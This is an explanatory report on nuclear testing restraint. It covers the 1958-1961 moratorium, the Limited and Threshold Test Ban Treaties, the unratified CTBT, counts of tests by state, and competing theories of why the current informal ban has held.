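# Nuclear testing restraint from the 1958 moratorium to the unratified Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

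## Nuclear tests and test bans: terms and a short chronology

A nuclear explosive test is the deliberate detonation of a nuclear device that releases energy through a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States carried out the first one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Seven other states have since tested, and the total now exceeds 2,000. Governments began trying to stop testing in the mid-1950s, at first because radioactive debris was reaching people far from the test sites. Later, they also sought to stop it because a state that cannot test has a harder time building new weapons. Their most ambitious attempt is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The treaty has never become binding law because it requires ratification by 44 specific states, of which eight have not ratified it and one, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification.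 The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have nevertheless declared no test since 1996.

### What governments learn from a test

The definition depends on the word "self-sustaining". A chain reaction sustains itself when the neutrons from each splitting nucleus split at least one more. Weapons laboratories run experiments that stay below that point. In a subcritical experiment, for instance, scientists use chemical explosives to drive nuclear material together, but the chain reaction dies out. According to the American government's analysis of the CTBT, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, the ban does not cover such experiments, computer modelling or the laser-driven fusion of millimetre-sized fuel pellets. Governments still disagree about very small tests near the point where a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining.

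Nuclear tests are experiments to determine a weapon's effectiveness, yield and explosive capability, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* of the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that prepares for the treaty and runs its monitoring network. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* says most tests were for developing weapons or studying weapons effects, meaning what the explosion does to its surroundings. The American Castle series of 1954 did both. Its planners learned about fallout and found that they could field a megaton-class weapon weighing under 10,000 pounds, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

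A government may also want to know whether a warhead stored for decades still works, and the United Nations' *International Day against Nuclear Tests* mentions the concern that weapons may become unreliable if nobody can test them. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Nuclear Testing* (2026) lists sending a political message among the purposes of a test. Pakistan exploded its first devices on 28 May 1998, fifteen days after India had finished its own series of tests, and few observers thought the timing was a coincidence.

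Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the tons, kilotons or megatons of TNT that would release the same amount. One kiloton is by convention 4.184 trillion joules, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. Scientists can work out the yield of an open-air test from the growth of the fireball and from the radioactive debris. For an underground test, outsiders depend mostly on seismometers. Seismic magnitude *m* rises with the logarithm of the yield *Y*, roughly as *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*, and the constant *a* depends on the rock around the device. The same magnitude can therefore fit a smaller explosion in hard rock or a larger one in soft, dry ground.

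Estimates differ even for famous explosions. The National Security Archive gives 50 megatons for the largest test in history, which the Soviet Union carried out in October 1961; the JFK Library gives 58. Such margins acquired political weight once a treaty set a numerical limit. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, and during the Reagan administration arguments over Soviet cheating still had that treaty stuck in the Senate, as Michael Krepon recalled in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*

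### Castle Bravo and the fallout problem

Fallout is the radioactive debris that falls to the ground after a nuclear explosion. An explosion at ground level draws up soil or coral, which mixes with the bomb's radioactive products and returns as contaminated dust. An explosion high enough to keep the fireball off the surface produces far less fallout, which is why the huge Soviet test of 1961 did less radiological harm than a much smaller American test in 1954.

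The American test was Castle Bravo, the explosion of a hydrogen device on a reef islet at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its planners expected about 6 megatons and got 15. The full story of the miscalculation remains classified, but Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the public explanation that the scientists had not realised how much their lithium fuel would add to the yield. Tests expose errors of this sort that calculations can miss, but this error harmed people other than those who made it.

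American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but did not clear the atolls of Rongelap and Uterik until two days after the explosion. A Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was working 14 miles outside the zone that the US Navy had declared dangerous. The Navy had drawn the zone to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. All 23 crew members came home contaminated. Later research put their exposure at 290 roentgens, at a time when the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the American weapons programme, allowed its staff 3.9. One of the men, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver ailments that the radiation may have aggravated. In January 1955 Washington paid Japan $2 million in compensation for losses from Bravo and other tests.

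The boat exposed what Washington had meant to keep secret and changed how people thought about the bomb. Inspectors found radioactive tuna, and the Japanese press called the dust "ashes of death". The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told the magazine Distillations that people now understood that contamination could reach them through their food, water and air, however far they lived from any target. In 1959, according to the JFK Library, radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that atmospheric testing harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90, a fission product, in the food supply. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a 2001 American government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused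 more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Scientists still argue about the effects of low doses. The damage to the Marshall Islanders is less debatable. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, the people of Bikini, where the United States carried out 23 tests, still cannot go home.

Calls to stop testing came within weeks of Bravo. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing, and representatives of the Marshall Islands petitioned the United Nations for a halt in their area. President Eisenhower saw the attraction. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had already advised against a moratorium. Their argument, which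 did not dispute the danger of fallout, was that the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that Moscow could use a pause to catch up and then break or abandon the agreement. They thought the political gain would be brief and the military loss far-reaching.

### How a treaty binds and a moratorium does not

A major treaty usually passes through three stages: signature, ratification and entry into force. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification has not yet consented to be bound by it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes such a signature as a sign of willingness to continue the process, with a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the formal act of consent, and the interval after signature gives the state time to obtain approval at home. The treaty becomes binding law for the states that have ratified it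 when it enters into force, under conditions normally set out in its text.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, President Kennedy signed the ratified treaty on 7 October, and it entered into force on 10 October, just over two months after the signing. The CTBT has still not entered into force after thirty years, because it requires ratification by all of the 44 countries it names, the Annex 2 states.

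A moratorium skips these stages. It is a suspension of testing that a state declares for itself and can legally end at any time. However, the United Nations guide notes that a series of unilateral declarations can amount to a binding agreement if the states intended one. It cites Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal as a case where a single government's statement counted as an international engagement. The nuclear powers have been careful not to signal such an intention. Comănescu (2026) reports in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, called the moratoria "voluntary" when he urged nuclear-armed states in November 2026 to keep them.

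Informal agreements and norms fall between a unilateral moratorium and a treaty in force. An informal agreement is an understanding between states that rests on statements or matching conduct. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct. A state that breaches it faces political consequences, whether or not any law requires compliance. Both are relevant to the current *de facto* moratorium, in which the major nuclear powers refrain from declared tests under separate national policies.

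A test ban treaty is legally binding, unlike a moratorium, but no treaty would make a return to testing impossible. The CTBT would let a party withdraw on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests to be in danger. Its negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test, partly because the United States wanted to stay able to resume testing. A binding ban would add delay, formal grounds for leaving and, in the CTBT's case, on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

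### The bans and what each left open

| Measure | Dates | States | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moratorium | November 1958 to September 1961 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | All nuclear tests | Resumption at any time; testing by others, such as France from 1960 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Signed 5 August 1963; in force 10 October 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and later parties; neither France nor China signed | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space | Underground tests whose debris stays inside the testing state's borders |
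| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Signed 3 July 1974; in force 11 December 1990 | United States, Soviet Union | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Underground tests up to 150 kilotons |
| National moratoria | From 1991 (Moscow) and 1992 (Washington) | Each state separately | All declared tests | Resumption at any time |
| CTBT | Opened for signature 24 September 1996; not in force | 188 signatories, of which 179 have ratified (2026) | All nuclear explosions, once in force | Experiments without a nuclear explosion; preparations for a test |

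The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the only multilateral test ban that has entered into force. Besides weapon tests, it forbids "any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments. The negotiators added those words so that no government could pass off a military test as a peaceful one. The drafters of the CTBT reused the phrase, as the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) shows. The United States thought it needed inspectors on Soviet soil to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, but Khrushchev would not accept as many as the Americans wanted. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors.

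The treaty worked as a public health measure. It ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, which had produced fallout that voters could find in their milk, though France and China continued such tests for years. It did little to slow weapons development. Burr and Montford go further and argue that it helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground explosions routine. The Arms Control Association's yearly figures support the claim that these explosions became routine. Of 2,056 tests in all, 1,456 took place after 1963, or about seven in ten.

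### Who has tested, and how often

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and eight of them have declared tests. The dates and totals below are those of the Arms Control Association.

| State | First declared test | Last declared test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 23 September 1992 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 29 August 1949 | 24 October 1990 | 715 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 26 November 1991 | 45 |
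| France | 13 February 1960 | 27 January 1996 | 210 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 29 July 1996 | 45 |
| India | 18 May 1974 | 13 May 1998 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 | 30 May 1998 | 2 |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | 3 September 2017 | 6 |
| Israel | None | None | 0 |

Israel's row is uncertain because of the Vela incident, a 1979 event over the South Atlantic that looked to many experts like a nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association considers the evidence strong and thinks Israel was the likely tester, in cooperation with South Africa. It leaves the event out of its count because no government or intergovernmental body has officially determined that it was a test.

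Totals also vary with the counting rules. The American figure becomes 1,054 if one adds 24 joint tests with Britain, which the table lists as British. Simultaneous explosions at one site count as a single test, so Pakistan's five blasts on 28 May 1998 make one entry, as do the eight charges the Soviet Union fired together on 24 October 1990 on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. These counting rules don't change the overall trend. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, CTBTO head Robert Floyd told the UN General Assembly in 2026 that the world had seen more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Ten tests have taken place since the CTBT opened for signature (two by India, two by Pakistan and six by North Korea), compared with 178 in 1962 alone.

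As the table shows, most of the states that stopped testing in the 1990s had already tested a great deal. The United States had conducted 1,030 tests when it stopped, while India had conducted three when it declared its own moratorium. An experienced nuclear power may lose less by not testing than a newcomer does. If so, thirty years of restraint could be due as much to weapons laboratories already having the data they needed as to any norm.

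James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, calls the present arrangement an "informal ban" that the world has largely observed. Earlier experience doesn't clearly show whether such restraint needs a binding treaty to last. The 1958 moratorium collapsed in 1961, after less than three years. The 1963 treaty has lasted more than sixty years, but it banned only the tests that its parties could move underground. Today's informal ban covers every nuclear explosion and has no treaty in force behind it, yet it has already lasted about ten times as long as the 1958 moratorium.

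## Four views on whether restraint without a treaty in force can last

People disagree about why today's informal ban on nuclear testing has lasted. The reason matters because a ban that rests on convenience could end when military plans change. Supporters of the test ban mostly credit a norm against testing. Some scholars of international agreements think that a promise outside a treaty in force is easier to abandon, while others suspect that states mainly keep promises that require little of them. Several American conservatives think that restraint mostly helps America's rivals. The scholars wrote general theories and said little or nothing about nuclear testing, so what their theories imply for it is largely inference.

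### The norm holds

Simon Cleobury, who heads arms control at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the most direct case for moratoria in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He argues that a moratorium binds a government politically, that most governments treat such a pledge much like a legal duty, and that it becomes more valuable the longer they keep it. He thinks the political consequences of ending a testing moratorium are much more serious than they once were, because refraining from tests is now an international norm.

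Others put more weight on how other states would respond to a test. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, predicted in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that an American test would probably set off a chain reaction of tests by others. Robert Floyd of the CTBTO warned reporters in April 2026 of a "spiral" that might never stop, according to Lederer's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026). The state that tested first would then lose much of what it had gained. Kimball (2025), in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, argues that the taboo on testing impedes more advanced warhead designs, so a state that breaks it gives its rivals a chance to improve their own weapons.

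A government that refrains from testing because it fears condemnation is responding to a norm, while one that fears imitation is making a calculation it could have made in 1958. Only condemnation has an obvious reason to become more damaging with each year without a test. The fear of imitation also disappears once another country has tested, which is why people who hold this view worry so much about the first test.

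In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026) described 1996 as the moment when "the world chose restraint". In *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future*, from United Nations in Ghana, he adds that governments make this choice again every year and could reverse it. He doesn't claim that the political consequences of testing grow each year. He thinks monitoring helps governments keep choosing restraint. The CTBTO's network has more than 300 stations and laboratories and can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about three per cent of the Hiroshima yield. It detected all of North Korea's declared tests. Without a way to detect a breach, no government would face political consequences for one.

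The length of the current pause in testing supports this view. Spaulding (2026) calculated in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* that, as of 14 January 2026, the world had gone eight years, four months and 11 days without a nuclear explosion. That was the longest gap since the first test in 1945, and there have been no explosions since. However, the gap would be just as long if the major powers had simply had no pressing reason to test. Since none of them has resumed testing, nobody knows how serious the political consequences would be.

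Cleobury acknowledges that moratoria have limits. They seldom include verification, a state can prepare in secret while it publicly abstains, and rivals who distrust each other may not believe the pledge. One of his examples should worry supporters of the norm against testing, because it suggests that matching pledges by several nuclear powers don't always become a norm for the rest. France, Russia, Britain and the United States have each declared a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, meaning the plutonium and highly enriched uranium at a bomb's core. China and Pakistan have not followed, and the treaty that the moratoria were supposed to encourage does not exist.

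He advises the five powers to renew their testing moratoria, ideally in a joint statement with a promise not to be the first to resume. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* also asks them to recommit, and says the risk of renewed testing is higher than it has been in decades. These appeals suggest that the norm does not grow stronger simply with age.

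### Legal form matters

Because no court can force a great power to keep its word, other states judge its promises partly by what it would lose by breaking them. Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that governments use treaties to make promises more credible, because a treaty publicly stakes the nation's reputation on keeping them. Governments often choose informal agreements because they are less visible and more equivocal. This lets them avoid a formal pledge and a ratification fight, reach a deal quickly and quietly, and modify or renounce it later. Lipson accepts that informal deals can also settle major matters, since one ended the Cuban missile crisis. But he argues that a government that wants an easy way out will tend to choose an informal agreement, so others should expect it to back out when the pressure rises.

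One of Lipson's examples, SALT II, looks a lot like the present test ban. It was an American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear forces that the United States never ratified. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviet Union reciprocated. President Reagan kept criticising the treaty, took more than a year to confirm the policy himself, and left unclear which parts the United States would observe. In 1984 and 1985 his administration accused the Soviets of violations, which they denied while making accusations of their own. In June 1985 Reagan repeated the commitment but reserved the right to respond in proportion to a new Soviet missile. Lipson writes that to an international lawyer the 1981 statement was a clear commitment, but neither Congress nor the courts had to treat it as one.

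Like SALT II, the CTBT is a treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. American officials now accuse Russia and China of breaching it, and President Trump has threatened to test "on an equal basis" in response. SALT II suggests how this kind of restraint might break down. Each side observes the limits only as long as the other does, and without an agreed way to settle accusations, either side can use an alleged violation as an excuse to abandon the limits.

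The legal scholar Andrew Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, asks why governments so often choose weak commitments when strong ones are available. They can make an agreement a formal treaty, accept compulsory dispute settlement or set up monitoring. Each of these increases the harm a violator suffers and so makes violations less likely, yet governments routinely leave them out. His explanation is that punishment between states is wasteful. The damages a company pays for breaking a contract go to the other party, but a state that breaks an agreement loses reputation, and its partner gains little or nothing from that loss. Governments know this when they negotiate, and each knows that it might one day be the violator.

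A formal treaty makes a violation less likely but increases the loss from punishing one. Let *p* be the probability of a violation, *B* the joint loss from the violation itself and *S* the further joint loss from the punishment. The expected loss is then *p*(*B* + *S*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is 10 and that a formal treaty cuts *p* from 20 to 10 per cent but raises *S* from 2 to 25. The expected loss rises from 2.4 to 3.5, so two sensible governments would prefer an informal agreement even though it is twice as likely to be violated.

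On this reasoning, a government that insists its moratorium is voluntary may be keeping its options open because it thinks it might later want to test. The theory fits the test ban imperfectly, because the nuclear powers did negotiate and sign a strong treaty, with a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections. Their restraint remains informal because ratification stalled, and only some of them are responsible for that. Guzman also assumes that informal commitments affect conduct less than treaties do, so his theory is not evidence for that claim.

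Abram and Antonia Handler Chayes disagree with much of this cost-benefit reasoning, but their *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the best illustration of what a treaty adds. In their example, the Soviet Union builds a missile defence system. If no treaty forbade the system, the United States would make some suitable military or political response, but if the ABM Treaty forbade it, the same construction would provoke broad hostility and damage relations for years. By the same reasoning, a Russian or American nuclear test today would cause less outrage than it would if the CTBT were in force.

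Critics of this view stress that three treaties ended while the moratorium held: the ABM Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and New START, which limited long-range nuclear forces, in February 2026. Defenders of the view can reply that a state does not break its word by using a treaty's exit clause or letting the treaty expire, but the limits still ended.

### Interest decides

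Suppose a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have chosen easier pieces.

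In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that a good record of compliance does not show that states can do without enforcement, because governments choose which agreements to make and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high compliance rate may therefore mean only that they have chosen promises that are easy to keep. A proper comparison of agreements has to take account of their "depth", which Downs and colleagues define as how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

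They support the argument with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both would gain from mutual cuts, but each is tempted to cheat, and the temptation grows faster than the gain as the cuts get deeper. With a 5 per cent cut, a threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to deter both from cheating. Deeper cooperation needs harsher punishment, and even a threat to retaliate for ever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

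The history of arms control partly supports the argument. By one estimate, SALT II left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, so neither side had much reason to break it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s imposed far stricter limits, and its parties cheated. Japan's battleship *Yamato*, for example, was 95 per cent heavier than announced.

Downs and colleagues offer two rough measures of an agreement's depth. They do not analyse test bans, but their measures give opposite results for the CTBT. The first compares an agreement with the situation at signing. All five major powers had already stopped testing by September 1996, so the treaty required almost nothing new of them. The second uses the earlier trend as the baseline. The world had averaged about 40 tests a year since 1945, so a complete stop was a drastic change.

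They would probably distrust the second figure. In discussing the missile and troop cuts at the end of the Cold War, they object to a baseline set by a political system that no longer existed. Nobody, they argue, would measure NATO's success by comparing wartime Germany with postwar Germany. Testing in the 1960s is a similar baseline. Lipson gives much the same warning, that shared expectations may reflect only each state separately doing what suits it.

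*On Compliance* came out three years before this attack and was one of its main targets. Chayes and Chayes argue that no one can prove either that states generally keep their agreements or that they break them whenever it benefits them. For example, they ask how one should weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat both claims as working assumptions and prefer the assumption that states tend to comply, for three reasons. Officials have little time to reconsider every commitment, so they follow the rule unless someone makes a strong case against it. Long negotiations also change what governments think their interests are. And officials generally feel obliged to obey the law, including treaties.

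The point about routine applies easily to testing. A government that has not tested for thirty years has built its budgets and laboratories around not testing, and an official who wants to change that would have to persuade many people. The point about a sense of legal obligation applies less well, because Chayes and Chayes are writing about treaties in force.

The two camps also disagree about monitoring. Chayes and Chayes argue that likely discovery deters a violator even without sanctions, because it reduces what the violator can hope to gain. Downs and colleagues reply that discovery matters because of the reaction it provokes. They point to oil tankers, which for decades discharged far more oil at sea than the rules allowed. From 1978 new rules required separate ballast tanks, which were easy to inspect, and compliance became almost perfect. But ports could also detain a ship without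 the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. North Korea conducted five more nuclear tests after the monitoring network detected its first, which counts against the idea that discovery is enough.

### Restraint favours cheats

In 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that Moscow would use a moratorium to catch up and then break it. People who make this argument now also cite China. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, published *The Return of Peace Through Strength* (2024) in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Raw Story's *'Terrible idea': Trump adviser's plan for nukes sets off panic among experts*, he wrote that China's arsenal had doubled in four years and that the United States must stay ahead of the Chinese and Russian stockpiles combined. To do so, he argued, the country must test new weapons "for reliability and safety in the real world" and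 stop relying on computer models alone.

Robert Peters (2025), in *America Must Prepare to Test Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, asks for less. He wants the United States to be able to test promptly if the president orders it. He also argues that a test may be necessary to convince adversaries that America has resolve and a credible arsenal.

Neither argument depends on anyone cheating. The Trump administration, however, accuses China and Russia of conducting very low-yield tests, although nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. If they are true, the moratorium is one-sided. Russian and Chinese designers keep learning from real explosions while their American counterparts rely on old data and simulations, and the gap widens every year that the United States observes the moratorium. A long moratorium would then give cheats more time to learn,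 whereas Cleobury would see it as strengthening the norm against testing.

Nuclear strategist Keith Payne responds to the warnings of a chain reaction in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?* (2026). He complains that critics have used the same "action-reaction" argument against almost every American nuclear step for decades, as though rivals armed themselves only in response to Washington. The testing record gives him some support, since the American halt in 1992 did not stop five other countries from testing later. But the record cannot show whether Russia and China would have refrained from testing since 1996 if the United States had resumed.

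Kimball accepts part of the technical premise, acknowledging that very small explosions could escape the monitoring network and that on-site inspections aren't yet available. But he draws the opposite conclusion and wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites. His association and others proposed this in 2005, and some governments dismissed it then as premature. Such checks might satisfy someone who worries only about cheating, but not O'Brien, who wants new weapons tested whether or not China is cheating.

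Another difficulty for this view is that the United States has far more past tests to draw on than China does. If the moratorium ended and everyone tested openly, China would probably learn more from each new explosion, so resumption would be a poor way to protect an American lead. This objection is weaker if China is already testing in secret, which is one reason the accusations matter so much to the case.

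### Where the views part

Five questions divide these views. The entries below on legal form and interest apply general theories to a case their makers did not discuss.

| Question | The norm holds | Legal form matters | Interest decides | Restraint favours cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did Moscow resume testing in 1961? | The pause was too short to have become a norm | No government had staked its reputation on a treaty | Moscow expected to gain more from testing than from waiting | Moscow had used the pause to prepare |
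| Why did testing stop after 1990? | Testing became disreputable, and governments followed each other's example | Governments stopped because they expected a binding treaty | The Cold War was over and the laboratories had most of the data they needed | Washington really stopped; Moscow and Beijing stopped only what others could detect |
| How much does the unratified CTBT contribute? | A great deal, through a common rule and a monitoring network | Something, but less than a treaty in force would | Little, because the major powers had already stopped | Less than nothing, because it restrains only the honest |
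| Can others see a breach? | Yes, except for very small tests, which need inspections | Sometimes, but disputes drag on without a way to settle them | Perhaps, but it matters only if punishment follows | No, at the yields a cheat would choose |
| Does legal withdrawal change conduct? | Not immediately, if other states keep objecting to tests | Yes, it makes preparations and tests more likely | No, unless interests change as well | No, a cheat behaves the same way before and after |

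Another decade without a declared test would not settle the matter, because all four views can explain it. Governments that had something to learn from testing and no treaty to stop them would be better evidence. India, for example, has not tested for 28 years, although it stopped after only three tests, has never signed the CTBT, and has two neighbours with nuclear weapons. If states refrain only when they have little left to learn, India should have been among the first to resume.

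Someone who thinks self-interest determines whether states test could say that India refrains because it fears sanctions and isolation, and has an interest in avoiding them. That may well be true, but it is very close to Cleobury's argument that the political consequences of testing deter governments. Chayes and Chayes similarly object to theories of self-interest in general, because almost any behaviour fits them once reputation counts as an interest.

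Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 is more direct evidence on whether legal form matters, because it changed Russia's legal commitment but left the monitoring network in place. Russia has declared no test since. This counts somewhat against the importance of legal form, but three years is a short time, and a government could relax its limits on test preparations long before it tested anything.

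## The moratorium of 1958–1961 and why it ended

From 3 November 1958 until 1 September 1961 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out no declared nuclear tests. They never signed an agreement to stop. Each government announced its own pause on its own conditions, which changed over time. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, classes the moratorium as a success that later became a failure. Supporters of all four views on testing restraint can cite something from the moratorium. The declassified records, mostly American with a few Soviet ones, support some of their explanations much better than others.

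### Three announcements and no agreement

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was ending its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished an intensive series, and the Americans were about to begin one in the Pacific, so Moscow gave up little by stopping for several months. It would consider itself free of the commitment if the other nuclear powers went on testing, according to the news report *End of Nuclear Tests* in Papers Past. Eisenhower complained to Khrushchev that the promise came in bold headlines and the exception in small type.

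President Eisenhower went ahead with the Pacific test series and told the Atomic Energy Commission to add tests to it in case he decided on a pause afterwards. His advisers disagreed about which side a pause would favor. The Pentagon expected it to put the United States at a military disadvantage. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe thought that the United States would lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of 1958, so a pause would preserve that lead. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was more concerned with world opinion. He argued that as long as Washington insisted on testing, the world would see it as militaristic and nobody would press Moscow to accept American proposals.

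Eisenhower also wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer, at the Conference of Experts, to study whether tests could be detected by sampling the air for debris and by recording sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. As Burr and Montford recount, they concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left it unclear who would work at the posts and how the monitoring body would decide when a suspicious tremor called for an on-site inspection. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, told colleagues in December 1959 that the scientists had based the underground figure largely on a single underground shot, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*.

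The experts finished on 21 August. The next day Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He would renew the pause year by year only if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress. Khrushchev accepted 31 October as the opening date, but Cumming, the State Department's intelligence chief, pointed out in *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles* that Khrushchev wanted the talks to end all tests "for all time". The Soviet reply, which the United Nations circulated, proposed limiting the negotiations to two to three weeks, but they lasted more than three years.

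All three governments then tested intensively before the deadline. The Soviet Union, which now considered itself released from its March promise, carried out 17 tests in September and October. The United States conducted the Hardtack II series, which included underground shots meant to show how well seismographs could tell explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened.

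On 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer, but that the country would continue the suspension "for the time being". In private he was less indignant, and remarked that the weeks before the deadline had seen "more testing than thinking". Khrushchev had accepted 31 October as the date for talks, but there was no signed text to settle whether he had also promised to stop testing that day.

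### The promises of 1959

Eisenhower's offer covered one year. In late August 1959, with the talks still going, his government extended the pause to the end of December. Moscow replied on 28 August with a firmer pledge. According to a Tass statement quoted in *Atom Tests* (1959), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, the Soviet government had resolved "not to resume nuclear explosions" unless the Western powers resumed theirs. *A Test of Good Faith* (1959), in the Chinese magazine Peking Review, gave the same terms.

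The phrase "Western Powers" was ambiguous. McDonnell takes it to mean the United States and Britain. France, also a Western power, exploded its first bomb on 13 February 1960, although a country that had never tested could hardly "resume" testing. Moscow did not use the French test as grounds to resume its own testing at the time, but Khrushchev later cited France as a justification.

Support for the pause was weakening in Washington. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, argued on television that the country should test again, perhaps underground, as Time reported in *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, would accept an extension into 1960 only on a "week-to-week basis", according to Papers Past's *U.S. A-Test Ban* (1959). The Pentagon wanted to resume testing, but at a December meeting Vice President Nixon pointed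 out that this would be awkward for a president who had just made a goodwill tour and was planning a summit and a trip to Russia.

On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the moratorium would expire in two days. His government considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing", but would not do so "without announcing our intention in advance".

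From January 1960, the United States had promised only to give notice before resuming tests, while the Soviet Union had promised not to test first. The Soviet Union broke that promise, and the United States resumed weapon tests only afterwards, though Eisenhower had secretly approved experiments with yields below a pound of TNT.

The pause lasted 20 months beyond its original term. It also survived the late Soviet shots, the French test, a failed summit and a change of American president. McDonnell counts this part of the moratorium as a success. Neither government had any formal obligation to the other after the term ended, so something else must have kept them from testing. In the American records, the reason is mostly fear of taking the blame. As early as February 1959, Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, had said that Washington no longer expected an acceptable treaty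 and would now try to avoid being blamed for the failure to reach one.

### The quarrel over inspectors

Dillon's pessimism came from the Hardtack II results. In January 1959 the president's science adviser, James Killian, told Eisenhower that the smallest underground explosion the Geneva network could reliably detect was about 20 kilotons rather than five. American analysts had also concluded that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes than the experts had assumed, and a secret test could be passed off as one of them. Dulles foresaw that the Soviets would regard the change of position as "a breach of faith".

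The Soviets objected to the new data, and they were right about the earthquakes. The US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Its work was so secret that a review found the mistake only several years later, after the moratorium had ended. McDonnell counts the new data among the main causes of the failure because they convinced officials that cheating would be easy to hide. That belief was based partly on the overestimate, which scientists on both sides might have caught if they had been able to see the calculations.

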